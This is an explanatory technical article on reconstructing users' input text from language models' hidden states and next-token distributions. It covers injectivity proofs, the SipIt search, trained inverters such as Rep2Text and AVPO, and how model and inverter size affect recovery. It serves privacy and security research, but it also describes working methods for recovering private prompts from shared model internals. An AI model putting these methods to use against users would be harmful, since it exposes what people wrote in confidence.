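# How model size, instruction tuning and fine-tuning affect the reconstruction of text from a language model's hidden states

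## What it means to invert a hidden state, and which models are compared

Hidden-state inversion is the reconstruction of a language model's input text from the vectors that the model computes while processing it. These vectors, called hidden states, don't resemble words, and engineers have often treated them as safe to share. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes two settings in which an outsider receives them. A user's device may run the first layers of a model and send the resulting states to a server that runs the rest, or a safety auditor may examine the states for signs of factual error or an attempted jailbreak. In both cases, anyone who can invert the states can read what the user wrote. Researchers also use inversion to find out how much of an input the hidden states preserve.

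The models differ in size and training. Some were trained only to predict text, while others were trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Whether either difference makes inversion easier or harder depends first on what information the person inverting the hidden state has.

### From tokens to hidden states

Nearly all large language models are decoder-only transformers, neural networks that process text from left to right. The example here is Llama-2 7B, released by Meta in 2023 and often used in inversion research. Its tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000. An embedding matrix maps each token to a row of 4,096 numbers, and these rows then pass through 32 layers.

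In each layer, an attention step brings information into the vector at each position, only from that position and earlier ones. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The layer adds its results to the vectors it received, so the contributions of successive layers accumulate, as *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes. A hidden state is the vector at one position after one layer. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers, so an input of 16 tokens produces 512 hidden states.

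Only the state at the last position can depend on the whole input. After the final layer, the model rescales this state to a standard length (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of 4,096 weights for each token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of 32,000 scores, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits into the next-token distribution, a set of probabilities that sum to one.

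### What an inverter receives

An inverter is a system trained to take the states or outputs of a model, called the target model, and reconstruct the text that produced them. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) builds one from two parts. The first, an adapter, is a two-layer network that converts a hidden state of the target model into a few vectors that resemble token embeddings. The second, a decoder, is another language model that takes these vectors as the start of its input and writes the reconstruction token by token. Training used 640,000 Wikipedia passages, each paired with the hidden state it produced in the target model, and adjusted the adapter so that the decoder gave high probability to the correct next token at every step. In most experiments, training left the decoder unchanged.

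Rep2Text reconstructs text from the last token's hidden state alone. In a model as wide as Llama-2 7B, this state holds only 4,096 numbers, however long the input is. Zhao and colleagues used Rep2Text to recover roughly half the tokens in 16-token passages.

An attacker who holds the states of all positions has far more information, because the vector at each position starts out as the embedding of that position's own token. Dong and colleagues studied this case. When they also had the target model's weights, they didn't train an inverter but searched for input embeddings that led to the observed states after the same number of layers, then picked the tokens closest to those embeddings. They recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from the roughly 16.8 million numbers that made up its states at a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

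Researchers took an early interest in the next-token distribution because using it requires no access to the interior of the model. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) split the 32,000 log-probabilities of Llama-2 7B into 42 pieces and fed them as a sequence to T5-base, a language model with 222 million parameters. They trained T5-base on 2.33 million instructions, and it reproduced 27% of held-out prompts exactly. Success rates can't be compared across these studies because the texts, their lengths and the inverters all differ.

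### Why the distribution is nearly the last state

A list of probabilities over words seems a much poorer object than an internal vector. At the final layer it is almost the same object, and the algebra is short. Write h for the last-token state after normalisation and wᵢ for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token i. The logit of token i is the product wᵢ·h, and its log-probability is

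log pᵢ = wᵢ·h − c

where c is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The value of c depends on the input but is the same for every token. This is all that softmax destroys, as Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, explain: a constant added to every logit leaves no trace. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of 5, 4 and 3.

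Subtracting the log-probability of some reference token r removes the constant:

log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ)·h

Each difference of this kind is one linear equation in the 4,096 unknown entries of h. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 31,999 such equations. If 4,096 of them are independent, only one h satisfies them all, so the distribution determines the normalised state.

The condition is slightly stricter than requiring the unembedding matrix to have full rank. Even with a full-rank matrix, moving h in some direction may raise every logit by the same amount, and softmax would cancel that change. The matrix must therefore still have full rank after subtracting its average row from every row.

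Not every model meets the condition, so it has to be checked for each one. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) collected logits for many random prompts and counted how many independent directions they spanned. The count was 4,096, give or take two, for the first-generation LLaMA 7B, which has the same width and vocabulary size as Llama-2 7B. GPT-2 Small fell short, with 757 directions out of 768, but in the larger models tested the count was at or within one of the full width.

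Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) applied this result in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. They gave their inverter the log-probabilities of a random set of tokens instead of all 32,000. The set had only 100 more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions. For the base version of Llama 2, their inverter scored 59.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap explained below, while the older inverter, which used all the log-probabilities, scored 59.2.

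About 4,200 log-probabilities are thus enough for an inverter trained on them. Morris and colleagues had earlier blanked out parts of the distribution and found that reconstruction was poor until they restored nearly all of it, which suggested that the information was spread across the whole vocabulary. It now seems that their inverter was sensitive to the missing values because it was trained on complete distributions.

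Normalisation loses some information. Llama 2 uses a variant called RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, preserving its direction but not its length. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes all attainable states as lying on a sphere. The older LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also removes the average of the entries. Gupta and colleagues show that the learned rescaling after LayerNorm cannot restore what was lost. They also ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that the states had, on average, almost no component in the direction that LayerNorm removes. The practical loss is therefore mostly the length, one number out of 4,096. Even the length leaves a faint trace, as Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) point out in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, because the small constant that prevents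 division by zero leaves the normalised vectors just inside the sphere, by an amount that shrinks in larger models.

Rounding is the more serious practical limit. The equations have an exact solution in exact arithmetic, but production models may compute with 16 or even 8 bits per number, and nearly dependent rows then magnify small errors. Nazir and colleagues had this problem when they used the first tokens in the vocabulary instead of random ones, and reconstruction got worse. Morris and colleagues tested how much the small digits matter by replacing one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts and comparing the distributions before and after. The usual statistical distance between them, which gives most weight to likely tokens, can fall to zero as the changed word gets farther back in the text, but the 16-bit representations still differed. Information about distant words is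 largely in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, where coarse rounding would erase it.

The equivalence also holds only for the final layer. Zhao and colleagues mostly inverted states from the middle of the network, often layer 10, and the equations above do not recover those states.

### From base model to chat model

Pretraining produces a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions. Developers turn it into a chat model, or instruction-tuned model, through further stages of training. In one stage, supervised instruction tuning, they train it on instructions paired with good answers to teach it to give similar answers.

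Preference training usually follows. The model generates several answers to the same prompt, people or another model choose the best one, and training makes answers like it more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to these choices, then tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Other methods train the language model directly on the choices.

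Safety tuning is normally part of these stages rather than a separate one. Developers include refusals of harmful requests in the instruction examples and comparisons that favor the safer answer in the preference data. Comparing a base model with its released chat version therefore measures the combined effect of everything done in between and cannot isolate the effect of safety tuning.

Tuning usually changes a model's weights but not its architecture. Llama 2 Chat has the same width and vocabulary as Llama 2, so the algebra above applies to both. This is useful because the two works below that compare a base model with its chat version both inverted distributions rather than internal states.

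| Work | What the inverter or search starts from | Target models |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | One next-token distribution | Llama 2 at 7B, base and chat, with 13B and 70B as transfer tests; several sizes of GPT-2 |
| Nazir and colleagues | Distributions from 1 to 64 successive generation steps | Llama 2 7B, base and chat; Llama 3 Instruct |
| Zhao and colleagues | One last-token state | Base models only: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B |
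| Dong and colleagues | The states of all positions | Six models of up to 70B, among them Llama-3-8B-Instruct |

Only the one-step version of Nazir and colleagues' inverter corresponds to a single last-token state of the input. The versions that use many generation steps need separate treatment because, by the second step, the target model has written a word of its reply, and the new distribution reflects that word as well as the prompt.

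### How to score a reconstruction

Four scores recur in these works. Exact match is the share of reconstructions identical to the original. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of reconstructed tokens that occur in the original and the share of original tokens that occur in the reconstruction. ROUGE-1 uses the same two shares but counts a repeated word only as many times as it appears in both texts. BLEU also depends on word order. It averages the shares of matching sequences of one, two, three and four words, and penalises output that is too short.

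One of Morris and colleagues' examples is easy to score by hand. The original was "What are the rules of a sit-and-go poker tournament?" and the inverter wrote "What are the rules of a standard Texas hold'em poker tournament?" Counting whole words and ignoring the question mark, the original has 9 words, the reconstruction has 11, and they share 8. Token F1 is 2 × 8 / (9 + 11), or 0.80. ROUGE-1 is also 0.80 if both fractions weigh the same, since no word repeats. For BLEU, 8 of 11 single words match, 6 of 10 pairs, 4 of 9 triples and 3 of 8 quadruples. The geometric mean of those fractions is 0.52, with no penalty for length. Exact match is 0. (Published figures differ a little from such counts because they depend on how the software splits words, and some authors multiply by 100.)

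The example also shows that overlap scores can overstate how well an inverter reconstructs text. The inverter missed the one detail that distinguished this question from other questions about poker, and six of the eight matching words are a stock opening that a decoder could produce without any information from the target model.

A higher reconstruction score for one target model than for another is therefore hard to interpret on its own. On Llama 2 Chat, Nazir and colleagues' one-step inverter recovered 24.3% of prompts exactly, while the original design of Morris and colleagues recovered 17.0%. Both worked from the same distribution, so the target model cannot account for the gap. The same caution applies when testing whether inputs are easier or harder to reconstruct from a larger model than from a smaller one, and whether they are harder to reconstruct from a chat model than from its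 base model. If the scores differ, the hidden states may have lost information about the input, or the inverter may have failed to recover information that is still there.

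## Whether the input is determined by the hidden state at all

If two different prompts led to exactly the same hidden state, no inverter could determine which one the user had typed. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that under certain conditions the mapping from prompts to last-token states is almost surely injective, meaning that no two different prompts lead to the same state. Many researchers had assumed that the whole model loses information about its input, because parts of a transformer do merge different inputs. For example, normalisation removes almost all trace of a vector's length, and attention averages many vectors into one.

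### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, at least one attention head per layer and a width of at least four. Every component must be real-analytic, which means that a convergent power series gives its exact value near any point. Softmax is real-analytic, and so is LayerNorm, because it includes a small constant that prevents division by zero. The activation function ReLU is not, because it has a sharp corner at zero, but all 18 model families that Nikolaou and colleagues checked, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, use activation functions that are real-analytic.

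If the starting weights are drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, the probability that any two different prompts share a last-token state is zero. This remains true after any finite number of gradient-descent steps on the usual cross-entropy loss, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′. Write θ for all the model's weights and r(s; θ) for the last-token state, and define

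h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide when h is zero. Because h is real-analytic, it is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set of measure zero. A single choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case, so a random draw of weights makes them collide with probability zero.

For any two different prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that give different last states. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, they make every layer pass its input through unchanged. The last state is then the last token's embedding plus an embedding for its position, and they choose embeddings that make this sum differ between the prompts. If the prompts differ only in earlier tokens, they set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies information from it. Since the number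 of pairs is finite, the weights that cause a collision for at least one pair also form a set of measure zero.

Training might still push the weights into that set. One step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size and L is the loss. Such a step can squeeze a region of possible weights onto a set of measure zero only where its Jacobian determinant, the factor by which it scales small volumes, is zero. The determinant is also real-analytic, so one non-zero value again settles the matter. With all weights at zero it equals

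(1 − η²‖w‖²)ᵈ

where d is the model's width and w is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the target distribution. The length of w is always below 1, so this value is positive whenever η is below 1. A gradient step therefore leaves the probability of a collision at zero, and so does any finite sequence of steps.

The result therefore holds for any number of layers and any width of at least four, whatever the parameter count. It also holds after fine-tuning with the same loss, because the argument allows any finite number of training steps and fine-tuning only adds more.

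The theorem is about the state before the final normalisation, but in exact arithmetic it often extends to the next-token distribution. RMSNorm is injective if none of its learned scaling factors is zero, because the small constant in its denominator makes the output depend slightly on the input vector's norm. If the unembedding matrix also meets the rank condition given earlier, the distribution therefore determines the prompt.

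### Which models and later changes the theorem covers

The proof assumes learned position embeddings, which GPT-2 has. Llama models instead encode position by rotating the vectors that attention uses to compute its weights, so two different prompts can produce the same last-token state. This happens when one prompt is a single token and the other is the same token twice, with no start marker in front. Every position then begins with the same vector, so attention can only average identical vectors, and the last-token states match at every layer whatever the weights are. Llama's tokenizer normally prevents this by adding a start marker. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) states the theorem in a form that allows for such cases: at each layer, either some pair of prompts collides for all weights, or almost all weights produce no collisions.

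Nikolaou and colleagues' proof covers plain gradient descent and its mini-batch versions, however the batches are chosen. Developers usually train large models with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each weight's step using running averages of past gradients. Von Strauss extends the argument to Adam by treating those averages as extra variables. However, his lemma covers only plain gradient descent, and he describes the condition required for Adam as typical without proving it. He also assumes exact real arithmetic and excludes gradient clipping and low-precision updates, which are both common.

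Supervised instruction tuning uses the cross-entropy loss, so the original theorem covers it when the optimiser is gradient descent. Preference training generally uses other losses, which the original theorem doesn't cover. Von Strauss's version allows any twice-differentiable loss, provided the updates don't collapse regions of weights onto sets of measure zero.

The theorem doesn't rule out collisions after changes made without gradient steps, such as pruning and merging. Pruning sets some weights to exactly zero, so the pruned model no longer comes from a distribution with a density over all the weights. Merging averages the weights of several models, and we would need a separate proof that this average also avoids the collision set. Neither operation is known to cause collisions.

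Nikolaou and colleagues say that quantisation, the rounding of numbers to a few bits, can create collisions. It is also easy to create a collision deliberately by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding.

### Searching for collisions

Because real models compute with rounded numbers, Nikolaou and colleagues also searched directly for different prompts with the same hidden state. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections (C4 and The Pile) and Python code on GitHub, then compared the last-token states of all of the roughly five billion pairs. The models included three sizes of GPT-2, three of Gemma 3 and those in the table below. No two prompts had the same state at any layer, and the smallest distances were all far above 0.000001, the threshold for counting two states as the same.

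| Model | Weights | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | Full precision | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Mistral-7B | Full precision | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit (FP4) | – | – | 1.748 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full precision | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit (FP4) | – | – | 2.281 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4-bit (FP4) | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |
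| Phi-4-mini-instruct | Full precision | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 4-bit (FP4) | – | – | 18.368 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 4-bit (FP4) | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |

These minima are rough figures. In the paper's separate comparison with quantised models, the full-precision minimum is 1.274 instead of 0.620 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 1.136 instead of 1.274 for Mistral-7B. The paper also reports that quantisation more than doubles the smallest distance, but in that comparison 4-bit weights raised it by a factor of only 1.8 for Llama and 1.5 for Mistral.

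Distances don't consistently rise or fall with model size. They grew from the 1B to the 12B version of Gemma 3 and, with 4-bit weights, from the 8B to the 70B version of Llama 3.1. Of the two Phi models with 4-bit weights, the larger had less than half the distance of the smaller. TinyStories, with 33 million parameters, had a larger minimum distance than full-precision Llama-3.1-8B.

Raw distances are hard to compare across models because some models produce much longer hidden-state vectors than others. Von Strauss therefore divided distances by the average length of these vectors at each layer. He tested Llama 3 models from 1B to 8B and Qwen models from 0.5B to 3B on a pool of 100,000 film reviews and web texts. After this correction, separations were similar across model sizes within each family, but consistently larger in Llama models than in Qwen models. Architecture and training therefore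 seem to matter more than parameter count, at least up to 8B.

He also measured how far the state moves per changed token. This distance fell as prompts got longer, especially in the larger models, which he interprets as a closer approach to practical non-invertibility. But part of the fall comes from dividing by the number of changed tokens, since two unrelated 512-token prompts differ at nearly all 512 positions, while two 16-token prompts can differ at only 16. The normalised smallest distances, which don't involve this division, stayed fairly stable as length increased.

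Random samples might miss the most similar prompts, so Nikolaou and colleagues also ran harder tests. On GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, they took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each and compared the resulting states. They again found no collisions, in what they count as more than 343 billion pairs per model. The closest pairs they inspected in Llama and Mistral were pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

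In another test, 10,000 random passages of 50 tokens all ended with the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. Both models predicted "dog" every time, yet the smallest distance between any two passages' last-layer states was 3.494 for Mistral-7B and 6.227 for Llama-3.1-8B. The last state therefore still varied with the earlier text, even though that text did not affect the predicted word.

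Rounding the hidden states does more damage than rounding the weights. A model with rounded weights can still compute states in fine detail, whereas rounding the states can make two nearby ones identical. Von Strauss found no collisions when he rounded the states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits per number, but at 4 bits he found 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. He notes that his rounding was crude because he used one scale for each layer, so a few extreme values could make the steps very coarse.

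He also proved that if rounding or noise moves every state by less than half the smallest distance between any two states, no two states can become equal.

### Recovering the prompt with SipIt

Nikolaou and colleagues turned their theorem into an algorithm called SipIt, which needs the hidden states of all positions at one layer and the target model's weights up to that layer. Because each state depends only on the tokens up to its own position, the algorithm can recover one token at a time:

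1. Choose a candidate token for the current position and place it after the tokens already recovered.
2. Run the model up to the chosen layer and compare the resulting state with the observed one.
3. If the two agree within a small tolerance, accept the token and move to the next position. Otherwise, try another candidate.

If the tolerance is less than half the smallest distance between the states of any two candidates, only the correct token can match. In the worst case, the algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that is about a million tests.

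Trying candidate tokens in random order is slow, so SipIt uses gradients to choose which to try next. It treats the unknown token's embedding as a continuous vector, adjusts this vector to bring the predicted state closer to the observed one, and then tries the untested token whose embedding is nearest to the result.

SipIt exactly recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens on GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds each on average. The same algorithm trying candidates in random order also succeeded but took 3,890 seconds. An adapted version of HardPrompts, an earlier gradient method for finding prompts, recovered none.

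SipIt also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights. It took an average of 112 seconds per prompt for Mistral and 549 seconds for Llama, whose vocabulary is four times as large. For both models, it tested only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. These results may not demonstrate robustness to noise, because if the same rounded weights produced both the observed and the candidate states, the correct token would match just as closely as in an unrounded model.

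In a further test on GPT-2, SipIt exactly recovered 50 sequences of 100 random tokens, and did so faster than it recovered ordinary sentences of the same length. This shows that its success doesn't come from guessing plausible text (a language prior).

### The same states with a weaker search

Even with full access to the weights and the states of all positions, a different search may fail. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (July 2026) studied the last-layer states of GPT-2 Small. Their method also works from left to right and adjusts a continuous vector until the predicted state is close to the observed one. Unlike SipIt, it tests real tokens only after the adjustment ends. It then tests the nearest tokens in order and accepts the first that reproduces the state. If none does, it accepts the nearest token anyway.

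| Setting | Maximum steps per token | Candidates tested at most | Text | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | Wikipedia | 10.0% of 100 |
| Fast | 600 | 100 | C4 | 35.0% of 100 |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | C4 | 66.9% of 450 |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | C4 | 97.5% of 200 |

All prompts had ten tokens. Słowikowski and Majewski credit the longer candidate list for the improvement from 66.9% to 97.5%, but they also doubled the number of steps. With 2,000 steps and the shorter list, the method reached about 84%, so both changes seem to have helped.

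Most failures involved very common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. In the baseline test, 417 of the 542 wrong tokens began with a space, which in GPT-2 marks the start of a word. The paper's explanation is that common words crowd together in one region of the embedding matrix, where a small error in the continuous vector can make another word the nearest. Names, technical terms and digits lie farther apart and were recovered much more reliably. An attacker may therefore fail to recover some prompts in full but still learn the private details in them.

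A wrong token also disrupts the rest of the reconstruction, because the method computes every later state from the wrong prefix. The mismatch between predicted and observed states then rises sharply. By the end of a prompt, successful and failed reconstructions differed in total mismatch by about ten orders of magnitude, so an attacker can detect a failure without knowing the original text.

Słowikowski and Majewski tested SipIt and their own method on the same 100 prompts. SipIt recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token. Their method recovered 73% at 17.8 seconds per token with its baseline setting and 96% at 30.6 seconds with its high-accuracy setting. The hidden states contained the same information each time, so the differences in recovery came entirely from the search.

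### Why injective doesn't mean easy to invert

One might argue from these results that if the mapping from prompts to hidden states is injective, and therefore invertible, neither a model's size nor its tuning can make the states harder to invert.

Injectivity is well supported for real-number arithmetic, with the exceptions above, but it cannot hold for all prompts when numbers are stored with finite precision. A last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Choosing one of about 128,000 vocabulary items takes 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states. The model accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens, so some different prompts must produce the same state. However, nearly all possible sequences are gibberish, and the tests suggest that such collisions between ordinary texts are very rare, if they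 occur at all.

An injective mapping can be inverted in the mathematical sense. Each state belongs to one prompt, so an unlimited table of prompts and states would identify it. This doesn't mean that anyone can find the prompt in a reasonable time. A cipher with a fixed key is also injective, since otherwise the recipient couldn't decrypt the message, but the ciphertext is of little use without the key.

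SipIt is fast because it uses the model's weights and a separate state for each position. With only the last state, it couldn't check the first token before moving to the second. Trying every possible 20-token prompt on GPT-2 would take about 10⁹⁴ tests instead of a million. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from the last state alone to future work. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes SipIt as reconstructing the prompt from the last-token state, but the algorithm requires the states of all positions.

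The conclusion about size and tuning therefore applies only to whether the hidden state determines the input. Larger or tuned models can still be harder to invert in practice. Their states may lie closer together relative to the available precision, in which case less noise would make two prompts indistinguishable. Testing each candidate also takes more compute in a larger model.

An attacker who has the base model's weights but not the chat version's has to compute the candidate states with the base model. SipIt's guarantee then applies only if tuning has moved the states by less than half the distance between competing candidates. The theorem doesn't address how far tuning moves them (representation drift).

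A trained inverter can fail even on the exact weights and states it was trained on, because it can extract only the information that its architecture and training allow it to use. Zhao and colleagues' inverter, for example, missed about half the tokens. But Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at any layer in two of the models it targeted, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, so the information about the missed tokens was very probably still in the states.

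## What an inverter can recover, and how its own size changes the result

Mutual information is the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, but it doesn't account for an inverter's limits because it measures what could be learned with unlimited computing power. Comparing target models therefore requires a measure that accounts for the inverter.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed such a measure. One of their motivating examples is also a cipher: an encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans even if an opponent can't read it. They fix a class V of allowed predictors and calculate how much the best predictor in that class gains from seeing the data. For inversion, the predictors are inverters, the data are hidden states, and the thing to predict is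 the input text:

I_V(state → text) = H_V(text) − H_V(text | state)

Both terms on the right are average log-losses. The log-loss on one text is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the inverter gives that text. H_V(text) is the lowest average loss any inverter in V can reach with an empty input in place of the state, and H_V(text | state) is the lowest any can reach with the state. Suppose four texts are equally likely. With no state, the best inverter gives each text probability 1/4 and loses 2 bits. If the state lets it narrow the choice to two texts, it loses 1 bit, so the usable information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The recoverable information in a hidden state is its usable information about the input text, for a stated class of inverters.

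If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For an injective target model, that would be all the information in the text, because each hidden state would come from only one text. The model's size and tuning can therefore affect the amount of usable information only if the class of inverters is restricted, for example to networks below a certain size. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that the usable amount is usually less than the mutual information for such classes.

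Processing data can't add information, but it can make more of it usable. Morris and colleagues gave a 60-million-parameter inverter two versions of GPT-2's output, and it scored 38.5 on BLEU with log-probabilities and 29.9 with raw logits. Log-probabilities can be computed from logits, so the logits contain at least as much information about the prompt, but this inverter recovered the text less accurately from them. With a third version, which compressed the distribution using a learned projection, it scored only 4.1. Changing the form of the inverter's input therefore had a large effect, even though the target model stayed the same.

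The measure also has a version for single texts. According to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), this version can be negative, unlike the average. A negative value means the inverter would have given the correct text a higher probability without the state, which can happen when the state leads it to a confident wrong guess.

### Why a score is a lower bound, and what the decoder guesses

Training produces one inverter from a class, and rarely the best one. If its average loss on new texts is L, then

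L ≥ H_V(text | state) ≥ H(text | state)

where the last term is the uncertainty that would remain for a reader with unlimited computing power. That term is zero when the state determines the text, so even a very high loss doesn't show that the state has lost anything.

A reconstruction score is also a lower bound. If an inverter reaches a BLEU of 40, a better one might reach 60 or 90 from the same states. But a difference between two losses is a lower bound on usable information only if the estimate of H_V(text) is accurate. If researchers train the empty-input inverter poorly, they will overestimate H_V(text) and therefore the usable information in the state.

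The reconstruction also draws on the decoder's own knowledge. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, the prompt was a question about the Nobel Prize that gave 1937 as the publication year of Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*. The inverter produced a similar question about the Pulitzer Prize and *The Catcher in the Rye*, with that novel's correct publication year, 1951. The inverter seems to have recovered the question's form and general subject, then filled in the rest from what its decoder had already learned about novels.

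As with the poker question, stock wording can produce a high score. One of Zhao and colleagues' test passages introduced a list of 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards. Rep2Text's reconstruction had 14 films and the 80th awards, but its token F1 was still 0.77.

To measure how much Rep2Text could achieve by guessing alone, Zhao and colleagues trained three inverters with Mistral-7B as the target model, Llama-3.2-3B as the decoder and passages of at most 16 tokens. The first learned from states paired with the correct passages, the second from states paired with unrelated passages, and the third from states paired with the correct passages in reverse word order.

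| Text paired with each state | Training loss | ROUGE-L | Token F1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own passage | 1.329 | 0.474 | 0.477 | 0.782 |
| Its own passage, words reversed | – | 0.410 | 0.423 | 0.738 |
| An unrelated passage | 3.078 | 0.076 | 0.091 | 0.396 |

ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. BERTScore compares the words' meanings using vectors from another language model. Unrelated passages have a BERTScore of 0.396, so an inverter can score well above zero on some measures even when it has recovered nothing from the state.

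An inverter trained on unrelated pairs can learn only what Wikipedia passages usually look like, so its loss estimates H_V(text). If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, they are about 4.4 bits per token for unrelated pairs and 1.9 for correct ones. For a 16-token passage, the loss is 71 bits with unrelated pairs and 31 with correct ones, so Rep2Text recovered about 40 bits. This estimate is rough because these are training losses and may include a term that Rep2Text adds to discourage overconfident predictions.

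The control shows that the language prior alone gives a token F1 of only about 0.09. It doesn't show how much the prior adds once the state has revealed the topic and the decoder can guess names, dates and stock phrases. The reversed passages offer a little evidence on this. Knowledge of normal word order is little help in writing text backwards, but token F1 fell only from 0.477 to 0.423. Fluency therefore can't explain most of the recovery, though associations between words could still have helped.

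### How Rep2Text and AVPO read a state

For a 16-token passage, Rep2Text's adapter produces 16 vectors, one per token. It adds a copy of the original state to each vector, first converting the copy to the decoder's width if necessary.

Zhao and colleagues tested several versions of this adapter on the states of Llama-3.1-8B. Widening its hidden layer sixteenfold made little difference. Producing more vectors improved reconstruction up to 16, the number of tokens in the passage, but performance got worse with 32. Training on more data also helped, raising BERTScore from 0.636 with 10,000 passages to 0.782 with 320,000 and 0.798 with 640,000.

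*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a later inverter, AVPO, which also works from one last-token state. Its adapter converts the state into eight vectors. Two layers of attention then use 64 learned query vectors to collect information from these eight. The decoder receives the results, followed by a fixed question about what the representation encodes.

Rep2Text usually leaves its decoder frozen, but AVPO trains the decoder together with the adapter. It uses LoRA, which keeps the decoder's original weights fixed and learns small additional matrices. The training set contained 165,760 texts of up to 64 tokens, including encyclopedia articles, news, scientific papers, tweets and requests to chatbots.

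AVPO's main score measures how well another model, Qwen3-32B, can answer questions about the original text from the reconstruction alone. Each test text has one question about its gist and one about a detail. Qwen3-32B answers both, then grades each answer against the original text. The score is the average of the two grades and ranges from 0 to 1.

After this training, AVPO applies preference training to the inverter, leaving the target model and its states unchanged. The inverter writes eight reconstructions of each training text, and a reward scores them on the two questions and on how many of the original names and numbers they contain. If the best and worst scores differ enough, training makes the best reconstruction more probable relative to the worst. Zhao and colleagues ran up to six rounds, each starting from the previous round's inverter.

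### Larger inverters on the same states

Morris and colleagues made the best-controlled comparison of inverter sizes. They trained three sizes of T5 to invert the next-token distributions of the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters). All three inverters trained for the same number of steps on the same million examples, with prompts of at most 16 tokens.

| Inverter | Parameters | BLEU | Token F1 (× 100) |
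|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 60 million | 38.5 | 60.1 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 44.5 | 65.4 |
| T5-large | 738 million | 47.8 | 67.5 |

Each BLEU score has a standard error of about 1.5, so the gain from the smallest to the largest inverter is much larger than the error, but the gain from 220 million to 738 million parameters is less certain. Morris and colleagues did not test a larger inverter or estimate where the improvement would stop. With the smallest inverter, the scores for target models from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters were within about one BLEU point of each other, so in this experiment the inverter's size affected the score far more than the target's.

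AVPO's results follow the same pattern at larger sizes. The target model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and every decoder in the table received the same layer-31 states.

| Decoder | Before preference training | After one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.348 | 0.409 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.624 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.458 | 0.511 | 0.608 |

Zhao and colleagues also tested Mistral-Small-24B as a decoder for these states. It scored highest of the four decoders on both gist and detail, before preference training and after one round, though they show its results only in a plot. Larger decoders were harder to train because they memorised the training texts more easily.

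These decoders come from three model families, so they differ in more than size. The 8B decoder is also the target model, which may give it an advantage in decoding its own states. Only the step from 0.6B to 4B stays within one family, and it raised the score by 0.041 before preference training. The step from 4B to 8B added more, but part of that gain may have come from the change of family or from the match with the target.

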